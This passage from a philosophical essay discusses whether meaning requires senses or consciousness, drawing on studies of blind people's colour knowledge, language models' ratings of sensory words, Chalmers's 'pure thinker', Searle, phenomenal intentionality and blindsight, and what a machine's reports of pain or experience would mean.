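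| Sorted by | Agreement between blind and sighted people | Consistency of sighted people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, which sighted people describe most consistently. They should have done best on it if they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that its breast is red.

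Blind people also reason well about why things have the colours they do. In 2021 Bedny's group asked 20 blind and 19 sighted people about the colours of everyday objects. Both groups thought that two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, since a stop sign's colour matters to its function. According to Barratt's account for the British Psychological Society, blind people also made much the same inferences as sighted people about completely new objects.

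In 2025, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues extended this work in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual. All the groups gave more colours to objects that benefit from being colourful. The average correlation with a reference group of sighted people was 0.72 for other sighted people and 0.59 for blind people. GPT-4's correlation with both blind and sighted people was 0.5.

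Hauptman and colleagues report that in one earlier study all the sighted participants but only half the blind ones said that bananas are yellow and polar bears are white. The blind participants were better at working out colours from reasons than at recalling arbitrary facts about them. Current language models usually get such facts right because they are trained on far more text than any person could read, and retain more of it.

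A blind person who says that bananas are pink is wrong about their colour. She is not using "pink" for a texture, as Locke feared, so she can refer to a colour she has never seen. But colour may matter less to her concepts. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them.

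None of this shows that someone could have concepts without any senses, because blind people can hear, touch, taste and smell. Barsalou could say that they simulate how a cat's shape feels to the touch. Their knowledge of colour seems harder for him to explain, because colour can't be felt or heard.

### How language models rate the smell of a flower

Researchers can also use language models to study how much one can learn about sensory qualities from words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings. Some questions concerned features not directly connected to a particular sense, such as how exciting a word is. Others asked how much one experiences a thing through a particular sense, such as a flower by smell, or through actions of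 a particular body part, such as the torso.

People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues used how similar one person's ratings were to another's as their benchmark. For each feature, they checked whether a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of features for which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Non-sensory (out of 7) | Sensory (out of 6) | Movement (out of 5) |
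|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, improved on GPT-3.5 most for features closely linked to sight, such as how easy a thing is to picture. This suggests that images help, but the models also differ in other ways, so Xu and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of the images.

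The results may not apply to current models, which are much more capable than these four. They also don't settle whether models have the concepts. Xu and colleagues point out that text may mention the torso less often than excitement. If so, a model could fail for lack of information rather than lack of a body. The question about excitement was how exciting "human beings think each word is", which a system could answer well from knowledge of people's reactions without having any itself.

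### A mind with no senses at all

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding*, considers a more extreme case than blindness, a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses and can't form mental images. He argues that such a being is possible, which would refute the argument that language models can't think because thinking requires senses. He adds that there may be other reasons why they can't.

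The idea that a mind can think without senses is old. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so they don't touch. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm his own existence. Aristotle and Aquinas held that human beings need senses to think, but they believed angels could think without them.

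Chalmers asks us to imagine an AI system with no inputs that judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system seems conceivable, so he argues that we should accept it as possible unless we find a reason not to. The reasons he considers, including Barsalou's theory and Putnam's Twin Earth argument, make it plausible that *some* thoughts depend on the senses or the environment, such as thoughts about red or water. But ruling out such a system would require showing that *all* thoughts do, and Chalmers finds little evidence for that. He notes that even Barsalou allows that AI systems might have amodal concepts.

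The argument is convincing for arithmetic and logic, where a concept's role in reasoning explains much of its meaning. Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could also have concepts such as *cause*, *object* and *law*, and so could wonder what causes its thoughts or suppose that the world contains quantities related by certain laws. This is less secure because, as Newman showed, a claim about pure structure implies little more than how many things there are. To suppose anything more about the world, the pure thinker would need a concept of cause that was really about causes, and Chalmers doesn't offer a theory of how it would get one.

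Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker would lack many concepts. It couldn't fully understand *red*, *loud* or *painful*, or perhaps *walking* and *dancing*. It also couldn't think about Barack Obama or water as people do, because it would have no connection to them. If it could exchange messages in a language, it could acquire the concepts of Obama and water from other speakers, whose words have a causal history that leads back to those things. But it would still only partly grasp *red*. He compares the thinker to Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment who has learned every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room.

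The missing part of the concept might make little difference to what a machine can do. Chalmers expects that a powerful enough model trained on text would answer questions as well as one trained on images, if the text contained the same information. When Mary leaves her room and sees something red, she may not be able to answer any new questions about colour. She seems to gain an experience, and some philosophers think a being must have experiences to mean anything at all.

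### Searle on unconscious thoughts

A woman in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. Any theory that ties meaning to consciousness has to explain why her belief is still about Paris when she isn't conscious of anything. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle answered with the connection principle, which says that an unconscious state can have intrinsic aboutness only if it could, in principle, become conscious.

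Searle argued from the fact that people think of things in particular ways. A man who has never heard of hydrogen can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O. While he is asleep, his desire consists only of facts about his neurons. Searle held that no description of neurons or behaviour could fully determine that he wants water rather than H₂O. But his brain can produce a conscious desire in which he thinks of the stuff as water. Searle concluded that the sleeping man's state is a desire for water because it can cause that conscious desire.

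One can object that conceptual role also explains the difference. A desire for H₂O would be linked to beliefs about hydrogen, which this man lacks. Searle would reply that such links never fix a single meaning, as the permutation argument suggests. But then he needs to explain how consciousness fixes one, and saying that the man is aware of wanting water doesn't explain that.

The phrase "in principle" is also hard to apply. Searle allowed that injury or repression might prevent someone from ever becoming conscious of a particular thought. To distinguish such a thought from a brain process that could never be conscious, we would need to know what enables some brain processes to cause consciousness. Searle left that question to future research, along with the brain's causal powers in general.

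### Meaning that comes from experience

Other philosophers tie meaning to consciousness more directly. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that some experiences are about things solely because of what it is like to have them, a view called phenomenal intentionality. When someone sees what looks like a red apple on a table, her experience presents a red apple as being there. If the apple is a wax model, the experience is misleading, even if nobody has interpreted it. On the strongest versions of the view, all other meaning derives from experiences like this one.

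Supporters extend the view from perceptions to thoughts by arguing that thinking has its own kind of experience. Galen Strawson compared two people listening to the news in French, only one of whom speaks the language. They hear the same sounds, but the one who understands French has a very different experience. A critic might say that the difference consists of the mental images and feelings the words arouse, not of an experience of meaning.

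Supporters of this view say it can answer Quine's question about rabbits and undetached rabbit parts. They argue that thinking about a rabbit is a different experience from thinking about its parts, so we can know directly which one we mean. It seems that way to most people, but this restates the fact that a theory of content was supposed to explain. Experience alone doesn't determine reference either, because the twins on Earth and Twin Earth have identical experiences but think about different liquids. Horgan and Tienson accept that such thoughts also depend on the thinker's surroundings.

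Harnad thinks meaning requires experience as well as grounding. He has long argued that the ability to act on things may not be enough. Understanding a sentence feels like something, and a robot that could do everything a person can do might feel nothing. If it felt nothing, he thinks its words would be grounded but meaningless.

Grounding explains how such a robot would sort mushrooms, learn from mistakes and tell others what it had found. Harnad admits that he can't explain what feeling would add to these abilities, though he may be right that the robot would lack something important without it. If the robot called a mule a horse, it would still be wrong by the standard that guided its learning, and explaining how it can be wrong is much of what people want from an account of meaning.

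### Seeing without knowing it

Many theories of content don't mention consciousness. According to teleosemantics, a frog's state is about food because of what the state does for the frog, whether or not the frog feels anything. Barsalou says conscious experience is an optional part of a perceptual state. Chalmers describes his pure thinkers as conscious, but adds in a note that they need not be if a being without experience can think.

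Unconscious perception seems to support these theories. In the 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz studied what he called blindsight in a patient known as D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation and said he could see nothing in the left half of his visual field. When Weiskrantz asked him to guess, D.B. could point to lights there and tell horizontal lines from vertical ones far more often than chance would predict.

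Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues found something similar in healthy people in 1998. Participants pressed one button if a number was larger than 5 and another if it was smaller. Just before each number, another number flashed too briefly for them to see. They responded faster when both numbers were on the same side of 5, even if one was a digit and the other a written word. So the hidden number seems to have affected them through its value and not just its shape.

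If content does not require consciousness, these cases are easy to explain. Something in D.B.'s brain carries information about a line's direction, guides his answer, and is wrong when he guesses wrongly.

Searle would have to say either that D.B.'s state could in principle become conscious or that it isn't really about the line. The first claim is hard to defend if the operation removed the tissue that conscious sight requires. Some supporters of phenomenal intentionality deny that unconscious states have content in the full sense, and others say that such states get their content from the conscious states they are connected to. The philosopher Ian Phillips questions the evidence, arguing that people with blindsight have faint conscious vision that they are reluctant to report.

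These cases make it hard to maintain that every state with content must itself be conscious. They are weaker evidence about machines, because D.B. and Dehaene's participants were conscious people. Someone could accept that a conscious person has unconscious states with content and still deny that a system with no experience could have such states.

### When a machine reports an experience

When Hauptman and colleagues asked the text-only GPT-4 why it had given an instruction manual a certain number of colours, its answer began "Most I've seen", though it had never seen a manual. The theories disagree about whether GPT-4 made a false statement or only produced a string of words that people can read as one. They disagree in the same way about a chatbot that prints "I am in pain".

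On Chalmers's account, a system that could think and had learned the word "pain" from people could refer to pain, as Mary, who has never seen red, can refer to red. If it said it was in pain but felt nothing, its statement would be false. Unless it had felt pain, it would only partly understand the word. Chalmers does not claim that current models can think, so he leaves open whether any of them could make such a statement.

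On the strongest versions of phenomenal intentionality, a machine without experience can't mean anything by "I am in pain". The sentence still has the meaning that English speakers give it, but the machine is neither lying nor mistaken. Any machine that meant something by "I am conscious" would have to be conscious, so the sentence would be true whenever a machine meant it. We would therefore have to know whether the machine was conscious before we could tell whether it meant anything by the sentence.

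Harnad thinks a chatbot has no grounding, so he would reject its report of pain without needing to ask whether it had feelings. A robot with all of a person's abilities might use "pain" correctly when something damaged its arm, but he thinks it would mean what it said only if the damage hurt.

Teleosemantics allows a machine without feelings to have a state that misrepresents it as being in pain, but only if the state has the function of tracking pain. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of further training makes it doubtful that current chatbots have such a state. Raters can check what the capital of Australia is, but not whether a model is in pain, so they can only reward the reply they think it should give. A claim by a model trained this way to feel pain, or to feel nothing, would not be good evidence about what it feels.
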